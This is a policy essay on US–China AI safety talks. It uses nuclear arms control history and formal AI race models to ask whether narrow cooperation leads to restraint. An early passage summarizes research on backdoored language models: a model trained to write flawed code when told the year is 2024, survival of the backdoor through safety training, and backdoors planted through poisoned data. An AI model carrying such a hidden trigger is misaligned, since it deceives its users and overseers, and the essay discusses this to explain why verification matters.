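Pakistan was suspicious of American locks for its nuclear weapons, which suggests that a rival may not welcome help with AI safety. A Chinese laboratory would worry about a backdoor in American safety software, and an American laboratory would have the same worry about Chinese software if China took the lead.

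Ordinary testing might not find a backdoor in an AI model. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that, under standard assumptions from cryptography, someone who trains a model for another party can hide a backdoor that no practical test will find.

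A trailing state should therefore refuse a finished safety model and ask for a description of the method. Its engineers could then write the software, collect the training data and use the method on a small model. They could train a second model without the method and compare the two in ordinary use and when hired attackers try to break them. This takes time. The state would also need to check any training data it got from the leader, because a small amount of poisoned data can create a backdoor too.

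Even an honestly described method can have a weakness that only the leader knows about. It might work on small models and fail on larger ones, or American intelligence might know a way around it. China would have more reason to trust a method if American companies used it on their own most important systems, though it couldn't easily confirm that they did. Publishing the method would help, because researchers in other countries could look for weaknesses. China would also be safer adding the method to its existing protections than replacing them with it.

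The Soviets could avoid most of this in 1962 because they needed only the idea of a coded lock. Their own engineers could design and build the lock itself.

### What Washington and Beijing have offered

Neither government has publicly proposed giving the other its alignment research. Bessent expects an exchange of best practices, which would cover testing and human control, but The Straits Times also quotes him saying "we should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was less favorable to cooperation and included a section on countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Bessent also wants to use the talks to spread American values, which would make any gift of American research look political in Beijing.

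China's own action plan on AI governance, published the same month, calls on countries to share information about threats. But Beijing has also shown signs that it would be suspicious of a gift. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke thinks the talks should instead teach each side enough about the other's fears, and what it is doing about them, to keep suspicion from becoming an excuse for reckless acceleration.

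Most current proposals would likewise avoid handing over alignment methods. RAND considers it safer to discuss risk management and incident reporting than technical work. The experts in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) see room for cooperation on cybersecurity and crisis management.

If China wanted more than that, it could ask for help with a particular fault, as it asked about PALs in the 1990s. American officials would then know which system needed repair and could judge whether it was already in use. Beijing would also have to admit that its own engineers couldn't solve a problem in a Chinese model.

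## How do the race and the cooperation affect each other?

Scott Bessent tied safety cooperation to the AI race in one interview and separated them in another. In May 2026, Lawder reports, he said that China wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that he didn't think the two countries would be talking about AI if China were leading. In November he said that the pledge to keep humans involved in major military action had "nothing to do with competition".

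Safety talks can also change the race, by calming a government that feared the worst about its rival or alarming one that thought it was comfortably ahead.

### Does the American lead keep China talking?

A trailing country has some reason to talk about safety, since it may learn how the leader tests its models and it gains if the leader agrees to slow down. But a large lead doesn't reliably get a rival to negotiate. In 2024 the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as China, and China still broke off their arms control talks that July. It's unclear which government Bessent thought would refuse to talk if China led. If he meant Washington, his remark is better evidence of American willingness to talk than of Chinese willingness.

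The race also helped start the AI talks by producing something that frightened both governments. The discussions in May followed the scare over Anthropic's Mythos model. Bessent said on 10 November that the need for new kinds of risk management would grow as the technology advanced, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This effect doesn't depend on who leads, since a Chinese model as good as Mythos at finding software flaws would have alarmed American banks at least as much.

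Bessent also treats the American lead as a safety measure. Lawder and Chiacu report that in the same November interview he said American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that thinks this way has a safety reason to race harder, regardless of what the two countries agree to.

### The nuclear talks that China suspended

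American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control on 6 November 2023. In July 2024, China's foreign ministry said it was putting off another round because the United States kept selling arms to Taiwan, according to Liang's *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (2024). In June alone, Washington had announced sales of $300 million of parts for Taiwan's F-16 fighters and $360 million of drones and loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving at a target. The ministry said the sales had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere" and that the United States was fully responsible, according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). The State Department replied that linking arms control to the sales undermined stability and made an arms race more likely.

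Taiwan may not have been the only reason China suspended the talks. In *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why*, Union of Concerned Scientists analyst Kulacki (2024) also points to American tariffs, technology restrictions and military activity near China. Kulacki adds that the two sides wanted different things from the November meeting. The Americans hoped to learn about China's present and future nuclear forces, and one senior official complained afterwards that they had learned nothing new. The Chinese wanted the United States to abandon "strategic competition". On this account, neither side was getting much from the talks when the arms sales ended them.

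Cooperation survived a similar provocation in November 2026. New American limits on chips and rented computing took effect the day Trump left for Asia (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). China's foreign ministry objected the next day that the rule went against understandings between the two sides (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*). Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times, 2026, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*). Trump and Xi still met two days later, and they held hands and hugged briefly (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

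Taiwan probably matters more to Beijing than chips do. In 2024 the foreign ministry demanded respect for China's "core interests", its term for matters on which it won't compromise, but in 2026 it spoke only of "legitimate rights and interests". China also had more to lose by cancelling in 2026. Washington seems to have wanted the nuclear talks, a meeting of officials, more than Beijing did, so Beijing could punish the United States by refusing another round while losing little itself. In 2026 Xi was hosting an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen and still had a tariff truce to settle with Trump. This is a reason to put AI into the trade talks, as the two governments have done, because each then has other reasons to keep meeting.

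The comparison makes 2026 look a little better than it should, because a leaders' meeting is harder to cancel than a meeting of officials. There is no public record of the AI exchange that officials had promised for November, and China could still retaliate for the chip rule.

Some nuclear cooperation continued after the 2024 suspension. Biden and Xi made their Lima statement on nuclear weapons four months later. Each government can keep such a promise on its own, so neither can punish the other by refusing to meet. Bessent therefore has fairly good reason to separate the military pledge from the race. He would have less reason to separate the incident channel, which works only if officials on both sides answer, or negotiations over what counts as a "major" military action.

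### Suspicion abroad and pressure at home

Because they are competing, both governments hide much of the information that a safety discussion needs, and each may then suspect the other of having a different purpose for the talks. Chinese officials have reason to think that the Americans want intelligence, since former American officials have recommended AI talks partly as a way to learn about China's progress. The Chinese delegation used the Geneva talks of 2024 to protest against export controls, which gives Americans reason to think that the Chinese want chips.

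AI also makes it hard to judge who gained from a conversation. Rendall and colleagues point out that tests of a model's abilities are imprecise, so countries are likely to disagree about how AI affects the balance of power. Two honest delegations could each leave the same meeting convinced that they had given away more than the other side.

Domestic politics limits what negotiators can offer. Tang reports that many American lawmakers think the chip controls are too weak. The House has passed a bill from Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would extend the controls to remote access. One Senate proposal would let Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China. These bills don't address the safety talks, but if Congress could block licences, a president could no longer credibly offer Beijing chips in return for a safety promise. That might even help the talks by removing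 a bargain that each side suspects the other of seeking or withholding.

The Treasury leads the AI talks, while the Commerce Department writes the chip rules, and their officials don't always agree. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had voiced differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions before playing them down in the November interview. A Chinese negotiator therefore can't be sure that one department will honor a promise made by the other.

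### How talks could slow the race

Patell and Guest warn that foreign governments worried about American dominance might develop and deploy AI more recklessly. They suggest, among other things, that the United States publicly promise not to use powerful AI to undermine other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage its reputation.

This is a weak guarantee, because American voters might not mind a broken promise to a rival if their own country gained from it. But it doesn't have to convince Beijing completely. Chinese leaders may doubt that AI can give anyone lasting dominance, that the United States is about to get it, or that Americans would use it to destroy them. Patell and Guest argue that, given those doubts, a modest increase in confidence might be enough to keep a rival from attacking first. They answer the objection that reassurance is a concession by arguing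 that the United States would offer it to avoid a war, just as it sometimes designed its Cold War nuclear forces for stability instead of for the best chance of winning.

Accurate information about a rival's progress can also be reassuring. The United States rushed to build the atomic bomb partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) quotes Albert Einstein's later remark that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail. The truth would have been reassuring in that case because Germany was far behind, but a government that learns its rival is close may speed up.

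### A leader that can afford only its lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how this could happen with a simple model. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety effort, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

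A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values the other team's success at 1 − h, where h measures hostility. At full hostility, h is 1, so the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.2, that both know this, and that they are fully hostile. If A chooses a safety effort of 0.5, it scores 1.0. B can then choose 0.1, score 1.1 and win. B's AI would have a 90 percent chance of causing a disaster, but B gets nothing from losing, so it prefers a 10 percent chance of success. To prevent this, A has to cut its safety effort to 0.3, which raises its score to 1.2. B can't beat that even with no precautions. A wins with a safety effort equal to its lead, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

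The same reasoning works at lower levels of hostility. If A's lead is d, B can overtake with a safety effort just under s − d, which is also about what B can expect from winning. If B lets A win, it can expect (1 − h)s. A is secure when B gains nothing by overtaking:

s − d = (1 − h)s, so s = d/h

This matches the paper's rule, with s capped at 1. If talks reduced hostility from 1 to 0.6, A could raise its safety effort from 0.3 to 0.5, and the chance of disaster would fall from 70 to 50 percent. A longer lead would also help, which gives some support to Bessent's wish to stay ahead. But in the model a leader gains nothing from winning by a wide margin, so it uses its whole lead for safety, while a real government might prefer to extend the lead.

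The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* also show how the danger depends on what the teams know. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams, each with a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum.

| Hostility | Maximum capability | Neither knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
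| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the top row, consider a race between teams with capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger team realises that it is probably ahead and chooses a safety effort of 0.9, so the chance of disaster is 10 percent. If each team knows both capabilities, the leader can choose a safety effort of only 0.1 without losing its lead, and the chance is 90 percent. Openness helps when the gap is wide. With capabilities of 1.2 and 0.1, it cuts the chance of disaster from 40 percent to zero. Averaged over every possible pair of capabilities, openness does slightly more harm in close races than good in lopsided ones.

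In the bottom row, capabilities differ less, so a team can make up more ground by cutting safety. Teams that know only their own capability then take large risks, and openness makes the race safer. Complete ignorance is safest in all three rows because each team has an even chance of winning and would gain too little from small cuts in safety. No government can choose complete ignorance, since each already knows a good deal about its own laboratories.

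These results depend on the strong assumptions that the highest score always wins, that the teams choose their safety effort only once, and that only the winner can cause a disaster. They also depend on the assumption that every unit of safety reduces capability by one unit, whereas some real safety methods, such as training on human ratings, can make a model more useful.

### When luck matters

Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model, a country whose score is ahead by g wins with probability

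1 / (1 + exp(−m × g))

where m is the race's "decisiveness". If g is 0.1, the country wins 52 percent of the time when m is 1, 73 percent when m is 10, and 99 percent when m is 50.

Knowing each other's capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private only when m, which measures how much an advantage improves the chance of winning, is high. In the paper's main illustration, which assumes strong hostility, the threshold is an m of 6, where a 0.1 advantage gives a 65 percent chance of winning. Below that, cutting safety improves the odds too little to tempt two close rivals, and openness still helps by showing a weak country that it has little chance.

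They also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. This version fits AI better, because both countries release models. It is also more dangerous, because each country gets only part of the benefit of its own care and so takes less care.

The paper's historical cases give the theory mixed support. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed Americans that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and President Eisenhower gave priority to an American satellite programme he had been content to let run slowly. This fits the idea that openness speeds up a close race.

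Secrecy may have fuelled the Cold War missile race, but learning the truth evidently wasn't enough to stop the American buildup. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". American planners believed they were far behind, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that honest Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. But American officials learned in 1961 that they were ahead, and they still expanded the force to more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

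It's hard to say how decisive a small lead in AI would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing their results. As the uncertainty shrank, the work became secret and hurried. If AI that does its own research let a small lead grow quickly, being a few months ahead could become decisive. For now the leading models are often interchangeable, which suggests that small leads are not yet decisive. Officials might therefore do better to exchange information early, before either side thinks the race is nearly over.

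### Why a close race can be safer

*Racing to the Precipice* finds that a race is most dangerous when the rivals know they are tied. That seems to contradict Stafford and colleagues' finding that a capable and very hostile rival becomes less dangerous once it catches up.

In the model, the difference arises because a country that waits and learns more can build an equally powerful system more safely. In one illustration, using the most powerful system a country can build carries an 11 percent chance of disaster, while using one a step below its limit carries a 1 percent chance. A hostile country that is behind may gamble on the 11 percent system because it has little other chance of winning. If it catches up, it can have the same power at a 1 percent risk, because that system is now a step below its limit.

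This result also assumes that each country always knows how much the other has learned, and that one that learns enough can eventually use the technology without risk. That gives both a strong reason to be patient. Nobody knows whether advanced AI will ever reach such a stage, and waiting would be less attractive without it. Another assumption is that a disaster is always worse than losing, which a leader who regards defeat as the end of the nation might not accept.

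The models therefore differ on whether Washington and Beijing should want to know how close the race is, but in all three, less hostility never makes a race more dangerous. This shared result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Trager worked on two of the models and all three represent hostility in much the same way. Still, it suggests that talks should aim to make losing look less terrible and be more careful about revealing who is ahead.

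### Safety in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment proposes a form of cooperation that doesn't rely on binding agreements, which Sheehan doesn't expect soon. Each country would keep racing and would make its own AI safer for its own security, whatever the other did. The two would share some information about new threats and about ways to detect and limit dangerous capabilities. Officials would discuss the sensitive subjects, and the rest would be left to track-two dialogue, in which experts don't officially represent their governments. As a rough guide, Sheehan would probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable.

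Each country's safety work would continue if the talks stopped, so a suspension like the one in 2024 would do less damage. The talks would also focus on how carefully each side works rather than how powerful its models are. Sheehan argues that leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions will assume it has sacrificed safety to win. The plan doesn't rely on trust. If Chinese officials said they were testing for a particular danger, a detailed conversation would show the Americans whether the officials understood the problem.

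Sheehan accepts that people can understand a danger without acting on it. The officials in the talks may not control what companies or the army do, just as Soviet health officials didn't control the smallpox weapons programme.

Learning that a rival is cautious can also encourage a country to race. In the example above, B could overtake A because A was being careful. A leader can relax when it learns that its pursuer is cautious, but a trailing country that learns the same about the leader may see a chance to overtake it. It's also difficult to discuss precautions without revealing capabilities. A laboratory that explains how it tests whether a model can design a new pathogen is hinting at what the model can do. Sheehan would move to more general discussions if the technical ones became too risky, but each side would learn less from them.

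Sheehan also wants to keep chips out of the talks, and thinks the United States should walk away if China only wants looser export controls. The chip dispute could therefore still end the dialogue, this time from the American side. The two governments have since made their dialogue part of the trade consultations, where the negotiators' job is to bargain.

The plan's reliance on self-interest is a deeper problem. Suppose a safety measure costs a country $3 billion and prevents $2 billion of harm at home and $2 billion abroad. Neither country would adopt it out of self-interest alone, although if both did, each would spend $3 billion and avoid $4 billion of harm. Learning more about each other's methods wouldn't change that calculation. They would need an agreement that each will act if the other does. Sheehan treats such an agreement as a bonus, but concedes that safety in parallel might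 not be enough as the technology develops.

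## Does narrow cooperation lead to restraint or give cover for racing?

A single narrow agreement can both lead to restraint and give cover for racing. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 stopped American and Soviet nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, and was a step towards the 1996 treaty against all nuclear tests. Between the two treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union set off more than a thousand nuclear explosions underground.

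### The case for starting small

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed what he called an arms race in reverse. One government would announce a small concession, carry it out and invite its rival to respond in kind. If the rival did, the next concession could carry more risk. Under Osgood's rules, reprinted in the Oregon magazine Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), the government would spread its concessions across different fields and keep making them for a considerable time, even if the rival didn't respond at once.

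A state that starts small loses less if its rival ignores it. In the earlier example of accident warnings, a state that started sending them on its own dropped from 3 points to 1. If it sent only a tenth of its warnings, it would risk about 0.2 points instead of 2, and it would still learn whether the rival answered.

President Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, apparently without a plan. He announced in a speech that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered production of strategic bombers to stop, and within ten days of the speech the two governments had agreed on the hotline. They signed the test ban on 5 August. By autumn the exchange had stalled. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, quoted in the magazine, thought the exchange had succeeded too well. Moscow was now offering steps of its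 own, and Washington would have had to answer them just as West Germany was objecting and an election was approaching.

Small agreements can also create a group of experts who know each other and the problem. The political scientist Emanuel Adler traced how American ideas about arms control reached Soviet scientists, partly through the Pugwash conferences, and contributed to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that Soviet scientists with American contacts later encouraged Mikhail Gorbachev to suspend nuclear tests. Their influence depended on access to one leader, so it could have ended if he had been replaced.

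Sheehan makes a modest version of this argument about AI, saying that safety exchanges could lay a more solid foundation for whatever the technology later requires. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute goes further in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a 2026 collection of expert comments. He calls for crisis channels and suggests that Washington consider including China in shared efforts to protect critical infrastructure.

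### Each side measures the other's bomb

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States put off ratifying it for 16 years, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration said it couldn't measure Soviet tests accurately enough. In 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories met in Geneva to help the diplomats. They agreed on an experiment to compare the two sides' measuring methods, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

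Soviet scientists attended an American nuclear test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans attended a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Washington favoured measuring an explosion by timing how quickly its shock wave crushed a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. Seismometers could measure an explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but American officials called them unreliable.

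The results in Nevada embarrassed the Americans. Their cables put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty's limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant seismometers had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. The two governments later agreed on verification rules, and the treaty took effect in December 1990. Bucknall and colleagues cite the experiment as a case in which rivals' joint technical work made progress on arms control easier.

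*The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) points out that the cable method can't detect secret tests, because it works only if the testing country says where the bomb is. A complete test ban would depend on detecting secret tests. A former Pentagon official explained that some of his colleagues liked this limitation, because time spent on cables made it easier to hold off a complete ban. White House officials privately told *Scientific American* that they hoped the appearance of progress would draw attention away from people campaigning for a complete ban.

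The technical doubts were also weaker than they sounded. American analysts had based their formula for converting seismic waves into kilotons mainly on tests in Nevada, where hot rock weakens the waves. The same formula put an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska at 300 kilotons. The analysts knew about this error but corrected for only about half of it when they estimated the size of Soviet tests, and the US government then accused Moscow of "likely" violations for most of the 1980s. The experiment was good science and helped bring one treaty into force, but some of the officials involved meant it to prevent a stronger one.

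### Agreements that cost nothing

Alva Myrdal, who ran Swedish disarmament policy from 1962 to 1973 and later won the Nobel Peace Prize, thought this kind of behaviour was normal. In *The Game of Disarmament* (1976), she described the arms race as a cynical game the superpowers were playing against the rest of the world. The New York Review of Books observed that many people would see the failed negotiations for a complete test ban as proof of her charge that arms control consisted of "subterfuges and half-truths". In a 1967 speech, she had warned that a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons would mainly benefit the countries that had them. According to the Wilson Center's *Historicizing the Hegemonic Nuclear Order*, she wanted the superpowers to accept a complete test ban first, so that they would give something up too.

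Narrow cooperation could give cover for racing even if nobody intends it to. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, start from the finding that states usually keep their treaties even when nobody threatens to punish them. Some scholars had concluded from this that cooperation depends more on good management than on enforcement. Downs and colleagues compare that inference to judging a school orchestra by its mistakes after the school board has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. If the orchestra makes no more mistakes than before, rehearsals may be useless, or the orchestra may have switched to easier music.

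Governments can choose easy treaties in the same way. Downs and colleagues therefore measure a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries with tariffs of 100 percent agree to lower them. A larger cut makes cheating more tempting, so each country needs to threaten longer retaliation. A 5 percent cut requires a threat of two periods of retaliation, and even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

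States can violate a deep agreement that lacks enforcement, as they did with the naval treaties between the world wars. Downs and colleagues call the Washington Naval Treaty the most ambitious arms control agreement and the one with the most compliance problems. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent over its announced size, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit. Officials had expected cheating on warships to become known, but Downs and colleagues cite a historian who argues that the United States missed most of Japan's violations.

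The treaties that ended the Cold War are harder for this theory to explain. The 1987 agreement on intermediate-range missiles abolished a class of weapons, and the 1991 START treaty cut the warheads it covered by about 40 percent, with no formal punishment for cheating. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was collapsing, so nobody can say what Moscow would have done without the treaties. That's fair, but the hopeful view has the same problem, because the Joint Verification Experiment also took place under Gorbachev, who might have agreed to the verification rules without it.

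### When only one side slows down

Hawks separately complain that talks slow only the side that takes them seriously. Kenneth Adelman, who ran the American arms control agency under President Reagan, warned in *Arms Control With and Without Agreements* against offering Moscow whatever new idea some American faction favoured. He wrote that the Soviets would take the benefits "while persevering in their own objectives".

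Biological weapons are the best evidence for this view. President Nixon halted the American programme in 1969, and the international ban followed in 1972. Scoville (1977), in *The Politics of Achieving Meaningful Arms Control*, cited this as proof that one country's restraint can lead others to follow. The Soviet Union signed the ban but secretly kept making the weapons, including smallpox, and this became known only long after Scoville wrote.

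Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has voiced a related fear about AI, warning that the dialogue with China must not drift towards global governance. A hawk might add that courts, journalists and elected critics could hold American companies, but not Chinese ones, to a promise. But Sheehan notes that China has the world's most extensive AI regulations, including mandatory registration and testing of models, so it isn't obvious which country's developers would slow down more.

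### Counting explosions before and after 1963

The Limited Test Ban Treaty is a good test of these views because both sides' explosions are easy to count. The figures come from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* (1997).

| Year | US, atmospheric | US, underground | Soviet, atmospheric | Soviet, underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0 | 10 | 58 | 1 |
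| 1962 | 39 | 57 | 78 | 1 |
| 1963 (treaty signed in August) | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964 | 0 | 45 | 0 | 9 |
| 1965 | 0 | 38 | 0 | 14 |
| 1966 | 0 | 48 | 0 | 18 |
| 1967 | 0 | 42 | 0 | 17 |
| 1968 | 0 | 56 | 0 | 17 |

Scoville complained that the superpowers had moved their tests underground and then tested at an even higher rate. Their combined long-run average did rise, from about 43 tests a year in the 12 years to 1962, which included a two-year pause, to about 54 a year in the 12 years from 1964. But they never again came close to the 175 tests of 1962. Scoville concluded that the treaty was an environmental agreement rather than an arms control agreement. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Limits of Arm Control* also describes the treaty as having minor relevance to the deployment of nuclear weapons.

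The treaty let American laboratories carry on much as before, while Soviet ones had to change almost their whole method. By the end of 1962 the United States had carried out 89 underground tests and the Soviet Union two. Soviet laboratories managed only nine tests in 1964. From 1964 to 1970 the United States tested 314 times and the Soviet Union 110, so the hawks' fear was misplaced here. Hawks had a better case in 1961, when Moscow abandoned an informal pause in testing and carried out 59 tests in the last four months of the year.

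The average person's radiation dose from nuclear tests peaked at 0.14 millisieverts in 1963, about 6 percent of the dose from natural sources, and had dropped almost tenfold by 1979, according to a UN scientific committee's *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000). The drop would have been larger if France and China had joined the treaty, but they never did and carried out 69 more atmospheric tests between them.

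But fallout was also what had alarmed the public, so much of the pressure to stop testing altogether faded with it. Later events in Kazakhstan support this explanation. According to van der Vink and Paine, two Soviet underground tests leaked radioactive material in 1989, and the leaks set off a popular movement against the test site, which closed in 1991. An AI agreement that prevented small, visible accidents could likewise weaken public demands for limits on the systems that cause them.

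The treaty did lead to further limits on testing, but slowly. It committed its members to keep negotiating, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 repeated that pledge. The two sides agreed to the 150-kiloton limit in 1974 but delayed its start until March 1976. Scoville found that the United States used those 20 months to carry out 15 tests above the limit, compared with three in the previous three years. A complete ban followed in 1996, after the Cold War. It still isn't in force, because nine key states haven't ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, North Korea is the only country known to have tested since 1998, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

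It's hard to know whether a complete ban on nuclear testing was possible in 1963. Moscow had offered two or three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Even if they had agreed on a number, Kennedy would have needed two-thirds of the Senate, and Scoville thought Kennedy had to permit extensive underground testing to get enough support for even the limited treaty.

### A freeze on launchers, but not on warheads

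The SALT I agreements of 1972 are easier to judge. One of them, a treaty limiting missile defences, involved deep cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union both stopped deploying such defences, so each had less reason to build more missiles to get through the other's.

The other, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of long-range missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had no new land-based launchers under construction, and the Soviet Union could finish the ones it was building. Both could fit missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets. By the late 1970s, 550 American Minuteman missiles carried three warheads each and 496 Poseidon missiles carried about ten each. The agreement thus allowed about 6,600 warheads on 1,046 launchers. SALT II, signed in 1979, would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by another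 50 to 70 percent, according to Downs and colleagues.

The negotiations produced new weapons. Scoville reports that Nixon sped up the Trident submarine programme to win the Joint Chiefs of Staff's support for SALT I. The Pentagon also started work on a submarine-launched cruise missile, which the Interim Agreement did not cover. Henry Kissinger supported the missile as a bargaining chip for the next round, but the military refused to give it up. Scoville recommended instead that a government first stop a programme, see whether its rival responds, and only then write the result into a treaty. This is close to Osgood's method, although Scoville was one of arms control's harsher critics.

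### Is a dead end worth having?

Some cooperation would be worthwhile even if it led to no further agreements. Children born after the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty took in less radioactive strontium, a benefit that did not depend on the superpowers agreeing on anything else. Sheehan's plan for safety in parallel comes closest to this view on AI.

An example with invented numbers shows when a small agreement, such as a warning channel, might do harm. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster over the next decade is 20 percent, and a deep agreement would halve it. With a 30 percent chance of reaching that agreement, the overall risk is 17 percent. Suppose also that a warning channel would cut the risk by a tenth, with or without a deep agreement. If the channel doesn't affect the chance of a deep agreement, the overall risk falls to 15.3 percent. If it makes people complacent and a deep agreement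 less likely, the benefit shrinks, but the channel raises the overall risk only if the chance of a deep agreement drops from 30 percent to below about 11 percent.

If the channel cuts the risk by only a hundredth, it does net harm once the chance of a deep agreement drops below about 28 percent. Myrdal's objection is therefore much stronger against agreements that achieve almost nothing than against a channel that works. It is also weaker if a deep agreement was never likely.

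### Signs of a first step

The nuclear cases suggest four signs that an agreement is a first step and not just cover.

| Sign | Limited Test Ban Treaty | SALT I | US–China steps on AI, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It forbids something a party wanted to do | Yes, especially for the Soviet Union | Yes for defences, hardly for missiles | Nothing clear so far |
| It creates a body with staff and data | No | Yes, a joint commission that handled complaints | A channel, but with no named staff |
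| Its obligations grow | Yes, over 33 years | Yes, but deep cuts took almost 20 years | Perhaps, from nuclear to major military decisions |
| It survives a crisis | Yes | The limit on defences lasted 30 years | Too early to say |

The most useful sign is whether the agreement forbids something, because outsiders can check this on the day it is signed. The other signs can mislead. A body with staff can become a way to stall, as the talks over measuring tests did, and an agreement may survive a crisis only because keeping it requires neither side to give anything up.

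By the first sign, the US–China steps look shallow. Neither president gave up much in the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. The military pledge of November 2026 might forbid more, but Beijing hasn't confirmed it. An agreed catastrophic threshold would clearly pass this test, because laboratories in both countries hope to build systems that exceed the likely thresholds.

The Beijing summit of May 2026 produced a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment but only a promise of talks on AI, which leaves AI cooperation worse off for staff and data. The sociologist Junmin Wang, writing for DigiChina, thought the boards could help keep either side from arbitrarily wrecking the truce. Even a staffed warning channel would need companies to tell their governments about incidents.

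*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, argued that American policy towards China had blocked an international regime for AI safety and would continue to do so. The two governments have since agreed to a dialogue, even though the chip controls remain in place. But they have agreed only on measures that do not slow the race, as Downs and colleagues would expect. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing for DigiChina, expects Beijing to keep pursuing both guardrails and faster development of AI agents.

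None of this shows that the steps are a cover. The dialogue and the channel are about ten weeks old, and the test ban's first successor came 11 years after it, though AI may leave the two governments much less time than nuclear weapons did. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen went ahead despite new chip limits, but no AI accident has yet forced either government to choose between using the channel and protecting a secret.
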